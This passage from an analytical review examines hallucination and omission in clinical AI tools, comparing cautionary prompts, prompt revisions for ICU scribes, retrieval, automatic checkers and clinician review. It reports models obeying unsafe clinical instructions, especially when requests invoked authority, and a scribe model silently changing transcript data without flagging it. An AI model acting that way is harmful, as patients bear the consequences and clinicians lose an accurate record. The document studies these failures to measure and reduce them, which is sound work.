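Every case in the test contained a falsehood, so the 66% is the rate at which models accepted false information once someone had supplied it. In ordinary use, most requests presumably contain no invented disease or test. The share of all requests that lead to this kind of error is the share containing a false detail, *f*, times the rate at which the model elaborates on it, *r*:

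**Share of requests with this error = f × r**

If one request in 100 contains a false detail, the average model in the study would make this error in 0.66% of requests without the caution and 0.44% with it, so the caution would prevent about two errors per 1,000 requests. If one request in ten contains a false detail, it would prevent about 22 per 1,000. The study does not provide the share of requests that contain a false detail (*f*). It also does not measure errors on requests that contain only true information, and a warning about the user's information may do little to reduce those.

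*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of tests like this one, classifies the study as not mimicking real-world use because the researchers deliberately misrepresented the facts. That is a fair limitation, but false details also reach models by accident. A clinician can mistype a drug name, a speech recogniser can mishear one, and an old record can contain a diagnosis that a specialist later ruled out. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports on a larger test of nine models, using more than a million prompts. Models repeated false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes and social media discussions.

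A cautionary prompt could also make a model doubt the user and reject a real but rare test, which would be an omission if the clinician needed the answer. The hallucination rates do not measure how often this happens, because all 300 descriptions contained an invented detail. A developer could measure it by adding cases in which every detail is real and counting the unnecessary objections.

A general warning that the input may be wrong is less suitable for an ambient scribe, which is meant to record what people said, including a patient's mistaken account of their own medicines. If the model replaces that account with something more plausible, the note no longer matches the consultation. It would be better to instruct the model to record the statement and flag that it may be wrong.

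### Newer models and unsafe requests

The cautionary prompt worked even better on GPT-5. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) again inserted one invented detail into each clinical case. Without the prompt, GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. The prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%, which would be 23 cases out of 300.

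This may be because GPT-5 follows the text of a request more closely, which would make it more likely both to accept a false detail and to act on a warning. The result suggests that short cautions kept working as models improved, but one model is not enough to establish a trend, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5. With the prompt, the model still accepted about one invented detail in 13.

*Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment that tested many more models on a different kind of error. A team led by Mount Sinai gave 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, clinical cases that included unsafe instructions. The models had to choose between safe and potentially harmful actions. In some runs, the prompt also included a brief reminder to verify or escalate the request if it conflicted with safety.

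The short reminder reduced harmful choices in response to bad requests in 19 of the 20 models, and the overall rate fell from 16.6% to 10.1%. These choices were not hallucinations, since a model can choose a harmful action while stating every fact correctly.

The overall rates combine two sets of cases with very different results. The team used 501 variants of 50 invented templates and 100 cases based on real hospital discharges in MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, a preprint that appears to describe the same experiment, reports the two sets separately. With the reminder, harmful choices fell from 10.6% to 7.2% in the invented cases and from 46.6% to 24.5% in the discharge cases. Weighting these rates by the number of cases gives 16.6% and 10.1%, the overall rates Nordqvist reports. The overall rates are therefore low mainly because five-sixths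 of the cases were invented. A hospital whose work resembled the discharge cases would have benefited much more from the reminder, but about one choice in four would still have been harmful.

The reminder lowered compliance rates, but models still complied most often when the request invoked someone's authority or shifted responsibility away from the model.

| What the model did | Models and cases | Without the reminder | With it | Relative reduction |
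|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaborated on an invented detail (Omar and colleagues) | Average of six models | 66% | 44% | 33% |
| The same | GPT-4o | 53% | 23% | 57% |
| Adopted or elaborated on an invented detail (Omar and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% | 88% |
| Chose a harmful action (*Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*) | Open-weight models, invented cases | 10.6% | 7.2% | 32% |
| The same | Open-weight models, discharge cases | 46.6% | 24.5% | 47% |

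The researchers ran each combination of model, case and prompt repeatedly. All the answers fell into the same category in 80.4% of the groups of ten runs, but in the rest they varied, sometimes between safe and harmful. If a model makes a harmful choice in 10% of runs on a given case, a developer who tests a prompt on that case once has a 90% chance of seeing a safe answer. With ten independent runs, the developer would still have a 35% chance of seeing only safe answers.

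### Revising a scribe's prompt step by step

A prompt for writing a note has to be much longer than a one-line caution, and small changes to it can have side effects. Verma, Bains and colleagues (2026) documented such effects in *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* by revising one prompt three times. Their models wrote notes from transcripts of simulated ward rounds, in which doctors, nurses and pharmacists discuss each patient.

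Two physicians split one case into pieces of clinical information and compared them with each note. They classed each piece as correct, omitted, partly wrong, or present in the note but absent from the transcript. The last category, which the researchers call an error of commission, is a hallucination under a strict definition. The physicians worried most about omissions, so the revisions mostly aimed to make the notes more complete.

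The first version of the prompt set out the sections of an intensive care note. The second gave the model the role of a clinical documentation assistant and told it to review the transcript thoroughly. The third added a compulsory section for orders and medications and required each part of the plan to move from an observation to an action. The fourth adapted the wording to Anthropic's Claude models and separated new orders from discontinued ones.

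| Model | Prompt version | Correct | Omitted | Hallucinated | Partly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 57.3% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 10.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 61.4% | 28.7% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 73.8% | 16.9% | 0% | 9.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 69.2% | 18.0% | 1.2% | 11.6% |
| Model M4 | 1 | 66.0% | 24.1% | 2.4% | 7.7% |
| Model M4 | 2 | 43.3% | 40.4% | 3.0% | 13.5% |
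| Model M4 | 3 | 49.6% | 31.7% | 2.3% | 16.5% |
| Model M5 | 2 | 68.2% | 24.3% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Model M5 | 3 | 70.0% | 15.1% | 3.5% | 11.6% |

Revising the prompt raised the share of correct information from 57% to 61% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lowered it from 66% to 43% for M4. Two other models, which received only the first version, scored 34% and 45%, so scores on that version ranged from 34% to 66%.

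With the third version, M5 left out 15% of the information instead of 24%, but its hallucinations rose from 1.2% to 3.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a similar fall in omissions and no hallucinations. The researchers adapted the fourth version specifically to Claude. It did slightly worse than the third on every measure, but they still used it for the next phase.

Each row in the table describes one note about one patient, so chance could explain many of the smaller differences. In later cases, which had roughly 100 pieces of information each, 1.2% is about one statement. M4's drop of 23 percentage points is harder to attribute to chance.

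In the second phase, Verma and colleagues gave the fourth version to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compared their notes on five cases. The newer model got 80% of the information right, against 69% for the older one. It omitted information less than half as often (9.3% against 21.6%), but its hallucination rate was three times as high (3.9% against 1.3%). With only five cases, the difference in hallucinations was not statistically significant. The newer model's notes were also twice as long, averaging 1,094 words against 535, which left more room for both correct and invented information.

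The prompt's template probably caused some of the hallucinations. To avoid missing problems, the researchers had included a subsection for most organ systems, and the models sometimes wrote plans for systems that nobody had discussed. In one note, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that no transfusion was needed, although the team had not discussed it. In another line, it attributed a patient's anaemia to critical illness, although the transcript contained no discussion of the cause. The patient may well have been anaemic, but a colleague reading the note would think the team had considered the cause and reached a decision.

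The physicians rated most errors as having little or no potential for harm, and none as potentially severe or fatal. But they knew which model had written each note, and their initial agreement about errors was only moderate. They had also used one of the five cases to develop the prompt, which could have made the results look better.

Verma and colleagues think that further changes to the prompt might remove this trade-off. One option is to let the model write "not discussed" under any heading, much as the form in Menz and colleagues' experiment let it leave a gap. But the model may then also write "not discussed" when the information was there but hard to find.

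In a few places in the intensive care notes, a model also silently corrected an error in the transcript, apparently by inferring the right information from context. This improves the note when the guess is right, but Verma and colleagues warn that changing clinical data without flagging it could be unsafe. An instruction to stick strictly to the transcript would prevent some of the model's own mistakes, but it would also discourage these corrections and so preserve the speech recogniser's mistakes.

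### What clinicians add to the input

Clinicians can give the model more information so that it has less to guess. At the end of the simulated ward rounds, the team listed new and discontinued orders aloud, which matched the section that the researchers had added to the prompt. Verma and colleagues suggest that clinicians could organise their rounds to fit the note template more closely, but also say that future studies should check whether a scribe creates extra work.

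Tortus uses a more direct method, giving clinicians a box in its scribe where they can type relevant information that nobody said during the consultation, such as an examination finding. The company wrote a case study for the MHRA report using real consultations from its customers. It split each note into short passages and calculated the fraction supported by the transcript or the typed text, which it calls precision. Notes had higher precision when clinicians had typed something in the box.

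The reported coefficient for this effect is 0.98 on the log-odds scale. If *p* is the precision, the odds are:

**Odds = p / (1 − p)**

Without its safety features, 3% of the product's passages had no support; with them, the estimated share is 1.1%. The 3% figure reflects an average precision of 0.970, or odds of about 32 to 1 that a passage was supported. The coefficient of 0.98 for the safety features multiplies those odds by e^0.98, or about 2.7 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 4.1). This raises them to about 86 to 1, which corresponds to a precision of 0.989.

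That conversion is only approximate, because the company's model used a transformed score for each note and many notes had perfect scores. It is probably also optimistic, since the same calculation for Tortus's automatic checker gives 0.6% of passages remaining unsupported, while the measured figure was 1.0%.

The case study also counted unsupported passages that could influence a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. In an analysis of 580 real consultations, these passages were less common when clinicians had added information, with odds about 0.4 times as high (coefficient −0.91).

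#### Why the association may not be an effect

Clinicians typed something into the box in only about 15% of consultations, and they chose when to do so. Those who used it may have been more careful, had more experience with the product, spoken more clearly or placed the microphone better. Any of these differences could improve the note even if the typed text did not.

The consultations where clinicians used the box may also have differed from those where they did not. A clinician may have time to type in a quiet follow-up clinic but not in an emergency department, where overlapping speech makes transcripts worse. Templates and medical specialties could have a similar effect. Tortus found large differences in precision between notes and attributes them to audio quality, templates and user input, among other causes. Its statistical model accounted for the company having processed each consultation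 several times under different settings, but that does not remove differences between the two groups of consultations.

Another problem is how the company measured precision. Typed text counts as a source, so a line such as "chest clear" becomes supported once the GP has typed it. This is a benefit if the GP examined the chest and found it clear. But the typed text can also raise the score without removing any hallucinations. If a note has 50 passages and two are unsupported, its precision is 96%. If the GP then types ten more facts and the model copies them all into the note, two of 60 passages are unsupported and precision rises to 96.7%. The MHRA report's Tortus chapter acknowledges that the extra source probably explains the drop in unsupported passages that could affect decisions.

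Tortus could rule out differences between clinicians by processing the same consultations twice, with and without the typed text. It already has a system that reruns real consultations in the background under different settings. To avoid the measurement problem, reviewers could count the false statements in each version instead of calculating the share of statements that a source supports. Testing whether *asking* clinicians to use the box improves their notes would require a further experiment in which only some clinicians are asked.

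*Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, the test of models that read medical images, comes closer to the first of these experiments. The models assessed images both with and without clinical context, so differences between clinicians could not explain the result. Context lowered the overall hallucination rate and reduced mistakes about the type of scan or the part of the body from 6.8% of responses to 2.5%. That is unsurprising, since a description of knee pain suggests which joint is in the picture. Invented findings were more persistent, falling from 81% of responses to 67%. Context can help a model identify the scan and the body part, but it does not enable the model to read the image correctly.

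What users type can also make a note worse. Tortus tested this by adding text to mock consultations. One example asked the scribe for the most likely diagnosis and a treatment plan, which goes beyond its purpose of documenting the consultation. Without the company's safety features, 56% of notes from the mock consultations contained unsupported material that could influence clinical decisions, compared with 39% of notes from real consultations. The two sets of consultations differed, so the typed requests may not explain the whole gap. However, a filter for such requests reduced the 56% to 42%, which suggests they caused part of it.

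### Why a tested prompt is not evidence for a guide

The published reduction in GPT-5's hallucinations would not apply to a hospital prompting guide that told staff to add the same caution to their prompts. In both studies with invented details, the researchers attached the caution to every request in that condition. Verma and colleagues wrote their own prompts and applied them to each case. None of these studies gave clinicians written advice and then measured hallucinations in the output they obtained.

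The benefit of a guide depends on how often people follow it. Tortus's customers used an optional text box in about 15% of consultations. If clinicians added the caution to the same share of their requests, the average rate for the six models in the first test would fall from 66% to about 63%, compared with 44% if every request included it. For GPT-5, the rate would fall from 65% to about 56%, compared with 8%. These calculations assume that the caution works equally well for everyone. If the people who follow the advice already write careful requests, the benefit could be smaller.

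Clinicians may also change a guide's wording. They could leave out the part that matters, or combine the recommended text with a request for a complete and confident answer. A developer can test one fixed prompt thousands of times before release, but each reader of a guide may write a different version.

Prompting advice can also become outdated. During the intensive care study, one of the two best models became unavailable and a new version of the other came out. After such a change, a developer can rerun its tests and revise the built-in prompt for every user at once. A hospital would have to notice the change, retest its advice and persuade staff to replace a habit they had just learned. The experience with M4 suggests that retesting is necessary, because advice that helps with one model may do harm with another.

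On the other hand, a good guide could do things that a built-in prompt cannot. It might lead a clinician to check a drug name before typing it, say an examination finding aloud or mention that the patient has kidney disease. These actions supply correct facts that no general instruction contains. A test of a fixed prompt would miss these benefits, so it could underestimate a guide's effect as well as overestimate it.

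A proper trial would randomly assign clinicians to receive the guide or not and give both groups the same tool and cases. Some of the cases, but not all, should contain false details, and the researchers should record what the clinicians type. Reviewers who do not know which group produced an answer should count both hallucinations and omissions. The researchers would need to repeat the measurement some weeks later, when clinicians are busy and no longer have the guide in front of them. They should also count errors before and after the clinicians edit the output, since a guide could make clinicians more alert to mistakes even if it does not change the model's error rate.

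## Retrieval and automatic checking compared with instructions

Developers can also reduce hallucinations by changing the software around the model. The software can fetch trusted text for the model to answer from, check a finished draft against its source, or make the model pick sentences from a document instead of writing its own. These changes apply to every output, whether or not the user has read any advice. Their results provide a comparison for prompts and guides, though the tests differ too much for a simple ranking.

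### Answering from retrieved passages

Suppose the GP in the invented consultation asks a guideline tool which drug could replace ramipril. A typical RAG product works in five steps.

1. In advance, software divides the guidelines into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It converts the GP's question in the same way and selects the passages with the most similar numbers.
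3. It adds those passages to the prompt, with an instruction to answer from them.
4. The model writes an answer, such as "losartan", and cites a passage.
5. If the search finds nothing relevant, the tool replies that it cannot answer.

RAG therefore still depends partly on an instruction. The model can misread a passage or add something from its training, because it still generates each word the same way as it does without retrieval. But retrieval can supply a fact the model never learned, such as a recommendation published last month.

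### SmartGuideline in the MHRA's sandbox

AutoMedica's SmartGuideline searches a structured database of guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidelines for England. If it finds nothing relevant, it does not answer. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes how AutoMedica compared the tool with GPT-4o in February 2025. UK doctors each received a random clinical question from NICE guidance or the British National Formulary (BNF), the standard UK reference on medicines, and used one of the two systems without knowing which. People assessed every answer by hand.

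| Version tested | System | Answers | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | SmartGuideline | 413 | 0 | 35 (8.5%) |
| Prototype | GPT-4o | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
| Later version | SmartGuideline | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| Later version | GPT-4o | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

The number of SmartGuideline answers tested is uncertain. The pilot report gives 413, but the MHRA's report on its hallucination workshop gives 333 with the same 35 omissions, a rate of 10.5%. The pilot report's figure may include GPT-4o's 80 answers by mistake. Alternatively, AutoMedica may have run 80 more SmartGuideline tests without another omission.

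Zero hallucinations in 436 answers is a good result, but it does not show that the tool never hallucinates. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in 436 answers is (1 − p)^436. That chance is still about 5% when *p* is 0.69%:

**(1 − 0.0069)^436 ≈ 0.05**

The result is therefore compatible with a true hallucination rate of up to about 0.7%, which would still be far below GPT-4o's 5.3%.

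However, the 5.3% includes answers with no factual errors. Of the 23 answers, AutoMedica found that 12 had correct information that did not match the source material, 8 had an incorrect guideline source and 7 had factual errors, with some answers in more than one group. The definition puts a general-purpose model at a disadvantage because it isn't designed to stay within the NICE library. Counting only factual errors, its rate falls to 7 in 436 (1.6%), against none for SmartGuideline. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1.5% of the time, so SmartGuideline still does better, but by much less.

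The questions also suited the tool, because they came from the same kind of guidance as its library contains. AutoMedica counted an omission only when a system gave no answer or wrongly said it lacked the information, so an answer that gave the right drug but left out a contraindication would not have counted as one.

Some omissions depended on wording. SmartGuideline could answer a question about the "signs that indicate need for referral" for venous leg ulcers, but gave no response when a user asked for the "referral criteria". A prompting guide might help by advising users to rephrase their questions, but the developer, AutoMedica, can fix the problem for all users and is working on it.

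### When retrieval makes answers worse

The MHRA's pilot report recommends that official guidance encourage RAG. A larger study suggests that the benefit depends heavily on what the search finds. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) built a conventional RAG system with a broad medical library and gave it 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of medical exams. Eighteen medical experts then judged the passages it retrieved and the answers that two models wrote with and without those passages.

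Only 22% of the retrieved passages contained information needed to answer the question, and for 31% of the questions, none did. Retrieval reduced the share of factual answers from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and barely changed it for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model (39.5% to 38.5%).

The search looks for text similar in meaning to the question, but that text may not be useful evidence. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, it returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer. In another case, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen. It took the figure from the study it cited, which used that dose but did not examine its safety.

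Poor retrieval also caused omissions. When the search missed the evidence for an essential fact, Llama included that fact 39% of the time, compared with 47% when it answered without retrieval. The models seem to have left out facts they could state without retrieval because the retrieved passages did not mention them.

The researchers then improved the search by rewriting each question and filtering out irrelevant passages. This beat conventional RAG for all nine models they tested, but the strongest still did no better than without retrieval. On published clinical cases, conventional RAG lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 5 percentage points compared with no retrieval, and the improved version lowered it by 1 point. A strong model's training already covers most of what is in a general medical library, so the passages add little and can interfere with its answers. Retrieval should matter more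 for new guidelines, local protocols and patients' own records, which the benchmarks rarely cover.

SmartGuideline's task was easier because its library was narrow and the questions matched it. Its results show what RAG can do under those conditions. Kim and colleagues advise testing each system against the same model without retrieval.

### Checking a draft against the transcript

A scribe already has its source, the consultation transcript, so a developer can check the draft note against it. Tortus's *Hardening The Shell* explains the design of the company's checker, The Shell. The software looks for the exact sentences or short passages in the note that the consultation does not support, then deletes or rewrites them. It tests any new wording before putting it in the note.

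Deleting a false statement from a draft note can leave out information that a rewrite would include. If the draft says "no known drug allergies" and the patient reported a rash after penicillin, deletion removes a dangerous statement but leaves the note with nothing about allergies. A good rewrite would record the rash. Deletion is faster and cannot introduce new errors, so Tortus offers it alongside slower modes that attempt a rewrite.

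For its case study in the MHRA's sandbox, Tortus processed the same consultations with the checker on and off, so differences between clinicians or patients cannot explain the results. Such differences might explain the results for text that clinicians chose to add. Tortus processed the real consultations in the background, without changing the notes that clinicians received.

The main measure is again precision, the share of a note's passages that are supported. Tortus also measured the share of notes with at least one unsupported passage that could influence a clinical decision. It calls this "drift", because a scribe that influences decisions has moved beyond its purpose of documenting them.

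| Measure | Consultations | Checker off | Checker on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Real | 0.970 | 0.990 |
| Precision | Simulated | 0.979 | 0.997 |
| Notes with unsupported content that could sway a decision | Real | 39% | 17% |
| The same | Simulated | 56% | 13% |

A separate filter on the text that clinicians type had no significant effect in real use, and the table gives the results without it.

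The checker cut unsupported passages by two-thirds in real consultations (from 3.0% to 1.0%) and by about six-sevenths in simulated ones (from 2.1% to 0.3%). Tortus notes that simulated consultations lack the interruptions, background noise and overlapping speech of a real clinic. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concludes more generally that controlled tests alone do not adequately represent how a product performs in use.

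### When software does the marking

Tortus ran these tests itself and used software to score them. To decide whether an unsupported passage could sway a decision, the company gave GPT-5.2 the passage along with the full note and transcript. The model answered yes or no to whether the passage could change a diagnosis, whether it could change a prescription, and whether it could plausibly affect decisions in any other way. A note counted toward the 39% if any of its passages received at least one "yes".

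The last question is very broad. In real notes without the checker, 2.9% of passages counted as able to influence a decision, and 3.0% had no support at all. These figures come from different samples, but their closeness suggests that GPT-5.2 treated nearly every unsupported passage as important. The doctors in Asgari and colleagues' study rated only 44% of hallucinations as major, so clinicians would probably give lower figures than 39% and 17%. The fall from 39% to 17% could still be real.

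A more serious problem arises if the checker and the scoring software use similar tests, because errors that both miss never appear in the results. Suppose 50 of 1,000 passages are unsupported, and the scoring software recognises only 30 of them. If the checker deletes 20 of those 30, the reported share of unsupported passages falls from 3.0% to 1.0%, while the true share falls from 5.0% to 3.1%. The MHRA's pilot report calls this risk "circularity". In its case study on radiology reports, a language model gave summaries higher marks when they contained recommendations, even if radiologists thought the recommendations were inappropriate.

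The same problem affects Tortus's own figures. Tortus reports that The Shell removed 92.7% of 193,410 hallucinations in real consultations, but it counted only hallucinations that its own software had detected, and it used the same tests to decide whether each correction had worked. The share of notes with no detected hallucination rose from about a third to 86%. Tortus also reports that its closest competitor reached 74% on 50 general practice consultations, but The Shell has an obvious advantage in this comparison because it corrects its notes against the tests used to score them.

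#### A checker that people audited

Masimov and colleagues show how far an automatic checker's verdicts can differ from people's. Their system had GPT-5.4 answer cardiology questions from memory, split each answer into claims and used a cheaper model, GPT-4.1 mini, to compare each claim with European guidelines. The researchers reviewed all 606 claims the checker rejected, and a doctor confirmed the hallucinations.

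Only 284 of the rejected claims (47%) were hallucinations. Another 235 (39%) agreed with the guidelines, so the checker was wrong to reject them. Counting every rejected claim as a hallucination would have given about twice the true number. When a stronger model, GPT-5.4, rechecked the rejected claims, it confirmed 82% of the hallucinations but also rejected almost half of the correct claims.

The checker was also inconsistent. A single run found between 36% and 41% of the hallucinations that the audit confirmed, while three runs together found 71% to 80%. Repeating the check costs only cents per question, so a developer could afford to do it, but more runs would probably also produce more false alarms. False alarms can introduce errors, because the system tries to correct claims that were right. Of 75 distinct correct claims that the checker rejected, 15 were wrong after rewriting.

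Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of the final answers contained a genuine error, counting only claims that the checker was still rejecting at the end. To estimate how many errors it had accepted, they had the doctor review 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdict. Five were wrong, for an estimated error rate of 3.2% after weighting. Across all the accepted claims, that would be about 450 errors in 1,920 answers, compared with the 49 errors behind the 1.7%. The estimate is rough, with a range of 95 to 963, and the five errors were near misses, such as a threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. Still, the checker had probably accepted most of the errors that remained.

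### The trade between hallucination and omission

A note can have a high precision score and still be poor. If a note has 30 passages and one is unsupported, its precision is 96.7%. Deleting that passage raises the score to 100%, and it stays at 100% if the software also deletes ten true statements. Recall, the share of relevant information that reaches the note, measures omissions. Tortus's product calculates recall, but the company's case study in the MHRA report gives only precision, so it does not show how much correct or useful information the checker removed.

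Language models that judge notes may also miss omissions, a problem that *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) calls "omission blindness". One prompt in the paper is for finding factual errors in a note, such as fabricated content, misrepresentation and conclusions that go too far. A judge with that task can check the note line by line, but to find a missing allergy it would have to start from the transcript and work out what the note should contain.

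*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) describes a detector that identifies medical concepts in both the source and the summary, so it can flag both missing and unsupported content. The system revises the summary until the detector finds no more hallucinations or the system reaches a set limit. Developers can then use the results to train the model to prefer faithful summaries, which could prevent some errors in the first draft.

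The trade-off also depends on how strictly a checker defines support. Deleting everything that fails the literal rule in *Beyond Literal Summarization* would remove about a third of the average note, including many ordinary paraphrases. The looser rule would keep those paraphrases, but also some guesses the doctor never made.

Omissions can fall without a rise in hallucinations, however. Strict safety rules made SmartGuideline's prototype handle slight changes in wording poorly, and it had access only to NICE guidelines, although many of the questions were about drugs. AutoMedica added some of the BNF's drug data, and omissions fell to 1.1% in the later version, with no hallucinations observed. Better sources let the tool answer more questions correctly, whereas loosening the rules might have reduced omissions as much but produced more false answers.

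### Copying the source without rewriting it

Another way to prevent invented text is to stop the model from writing the answer. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) tested this for questions about hospital guidelines. The model first chooses the relevant guideline from a list. The software numbers every line of that guideline, and the model replies with the numbers of the lines that answer the question. The software then prints those lines verbatim.

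The model cannot alter a dose, because its reply contains only numbers. The researchers also tried telling a model to copy the text word for word, but this is a weaker safeguard because a model can fail to follow the instruction. The numbers-only method can still choose the wrong guideline or leave out a line that changes the meaning of another.

Three clinicians among the paper's authors assessed answers that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, gave to 96 questions about acute care. They compared line selection with a method in which the model copied the smallest set of sentences that would answer the question safely.

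| Clinicians' rating | Line numbers | Smallest set of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

The method designed for brevity left out something important in one answer in six. Line selection had no major omissions in 96 questions, though the true rate could be as high as about 3%. Its answers were longer, at 109 words against 45, and often included material the user did not need.

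The instructions probably explain much of this difference. For line selection, the researchers told the model to choose as many relevant lines as possible and to include a line when in doubt, while for the other method they asked for the smallest subset. The software prevented invented text in line selection, but the prompt still affected how much the model left out or added.

Long documents made the extra material harder to manage. When given full NICE guidelines, GPT-5 mini selected an average of 441 words per question, compared with 28 in the reference answers. An answer that long may be of little use in an emergency, even if it contains everything a doctor needs.

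Extraction suits questions about guidelines, where the exact wording matters. It is less suitable for a scribe, because someone still has to turn sentences extracted from the conversation, such as "it burns after I eat", into a clinical history that a colleague can use.

### What can be compared with a prompt

The cautionary prompt cut GPT-5's rate of accepting invented details by 88%, and The Shell cut unsupported passages in real notes by 67%. These percentages do not show which method would remove more errors from the same notes, because the prompt test counted whole answers to cases that all contained a planted falsehood, while Tortus counted passages in notes from ordinary consultations.

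The starting points also differ. The Shell works on drafts from a finished product, which presumably already has a carefully written prompt. If so, its 67% reduction came on top of whatever the instructions had achieved. AutoMedica compared a general chatbot with a complete product that had its own library, safety rules and settings. Its results show that the whole package worked, but not how much of the improvement came from instructions. To isolate the effect of retrieval, it would also have had to test the same model with the same instructions but no library.

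The methods are easier to compare by where they act. In the formula from the first section, prompts, retrieval and extraction lower the hallucination rate, *h*, while a checker lowers the share of hallucinations that gets through, *m*. If a prompt cut *h* by a third and a checker independently cut *m* by two-thirds, together they would remove 78% of the errors. The figure would be lower if the checker tended to miss the same errors that the prompt failed to prevent.

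None of these studies tested the same consultations with a prompt, a checker, and both together, with clinicians counting hallucinations and omissions each time. Tortus could run most of that experiment on its background system. By the company's own figures, about one in six real notes still contains unsupported content that might affect a decision after the checker has run, and the clinician who signs the note has to find it.

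## Whether clinicians catch errors, and whether training helps

In one experiment, physicians reviewed AI drafts with planted errors and missed most of the errors. Training might help, but in the main trials so far every participant received the same training, so the trials show how trained clinicians handle wrong output but not how much the training helped.

### Planted errors in draft messages

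Researchers can measure the share of errors that a clinician misses, *m* in the formula from the first section, by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many remain after review. Biro and colleagues (2025) did this with AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. The reviewing physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the objective errors and about the same share of the omissions, a result that *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites as a comparison for software. That puts *m* at roughly 0.7, so review removed about 30% of the errors. Omar and colleagues' one-line caution removed about the same share on average, although the two tests used very different tasks.

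The figure may be too pessimistic for scribes. A GP who reads a draft minutes after the consultation remembers what the patient said, while a doctor answering a message may have to open the record to check a dose. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and other healthcare, cites a much better result, in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of 88%. Those errors were probably easier to spot, because a misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense, while a language model's errors usually make sense.

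*LLM-assisted medical documentation*, a study in ophthalmology, gives examples of errors that a clinician could miss on a first reading. A draft might suggest a six-month review for a glaucoma patient who should return after three months because they don't follow their treatment closely. It might also repeat advice that is outdated because the evidence has changed. Most of the discrepancies the study recorded were obvious, so it does not show how common subtle ones are.

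*For the record* and *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* both describe omissions as harder to spot than false statements, but the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study caught the two kinds of error equally often. This may be because the tasks differed. Someone answering a message can compare the draft with the patient's question, but someone reading a summary of a long chart would have to reread the chart to notice what is missing.

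The omission blindness described earlier is severe in software. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, language models scored notes with and without a single planted error. Counting ties as half, they scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the design, when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Chance would give 50%. If people do catch omissions as often as false statements, a clinician whose scribe has an automatic checker should probably spend more of the review looking for omissions.

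A clinician who corrects an error in one place may leave it in another. The same researchers mapped 1,791 facts in their error-free notes and found that 32% appeared in more than one place. A GP who corrects "no known drug allergies" in the history could easily leave the same statement in the assessment or the letter to the patient.

Errors left in the record can also carry over into later AI output. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers added unsupported tentative diagnoses to hospital records, and the diagnoses then appeared in AI summaries of those records. Standard quality measures did not detect the problem. A clinician who checks such a summary against the record will find the diagnosis there and may take it as confirmed. The records dated from before language models and the added text was synthetic, so the experiment does not show how often such errors spread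 in hospitals.

### What clinicians change

Outside experiments, nobody knows in advance where the errors are, so health systems often look at how much clinicians edit AI drafts. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) points out that heavy editing uses up the time the draft was meant to save, and that poor drafts left unedited can harm patients.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots made little use of AI drafts, and that nearly all the drafts needed edits. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes Tai-Seale and colleagues' study of 10,679 replies in primary care. Physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer messages. In the published examples, they kept the draft's pleasantries but changed its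 substance.

This is compatible with Biro and colleagues' finding, because a physician can rewrite half a message and still leave a wrong date in the other half.

Physicians vary widely in how much they edit scribe notes. When Taylor and colleagues had physicians at the University of California, Davis, rate their own drafts, the vendor also counted the words that the physicians added, replaced or deleted. The median was 9% of the words in a note. One physician changed 1.9% on average and another 69.3%. Family doctors changed a median of 8.3% and ear, nose and throat specialists 34.4%, though the second figure comes from only 21 notes. Some of this variation must reflect taste, or how well the scribe suits a specialty.

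The amount of editing in a single note is a poor guide to its safety. Replacing "no known drug allergies" with "rash after penicillin" changes only four words but may prevent a serious reaction, while rewriting a paragraph for style can change fifty words without preventing any harm.

The unedited notes are more informative, but they give only a range. Physicians at Davis left 15% of notes unedited, and they found some problem in 32% of the drafts they rated. If they left only faultless drafts unedited, none of the unedited notes contained a problem. If they left drafts unedited regardless of quality, about 5% of all notes (0.15 × 0.32) entered the record with a problem and no corrections. The true figure could be anywhere in between, or higher if tired or hurried physicians both edited less and used the scribe in noisier visits. Edited notes may also have kept some errors.

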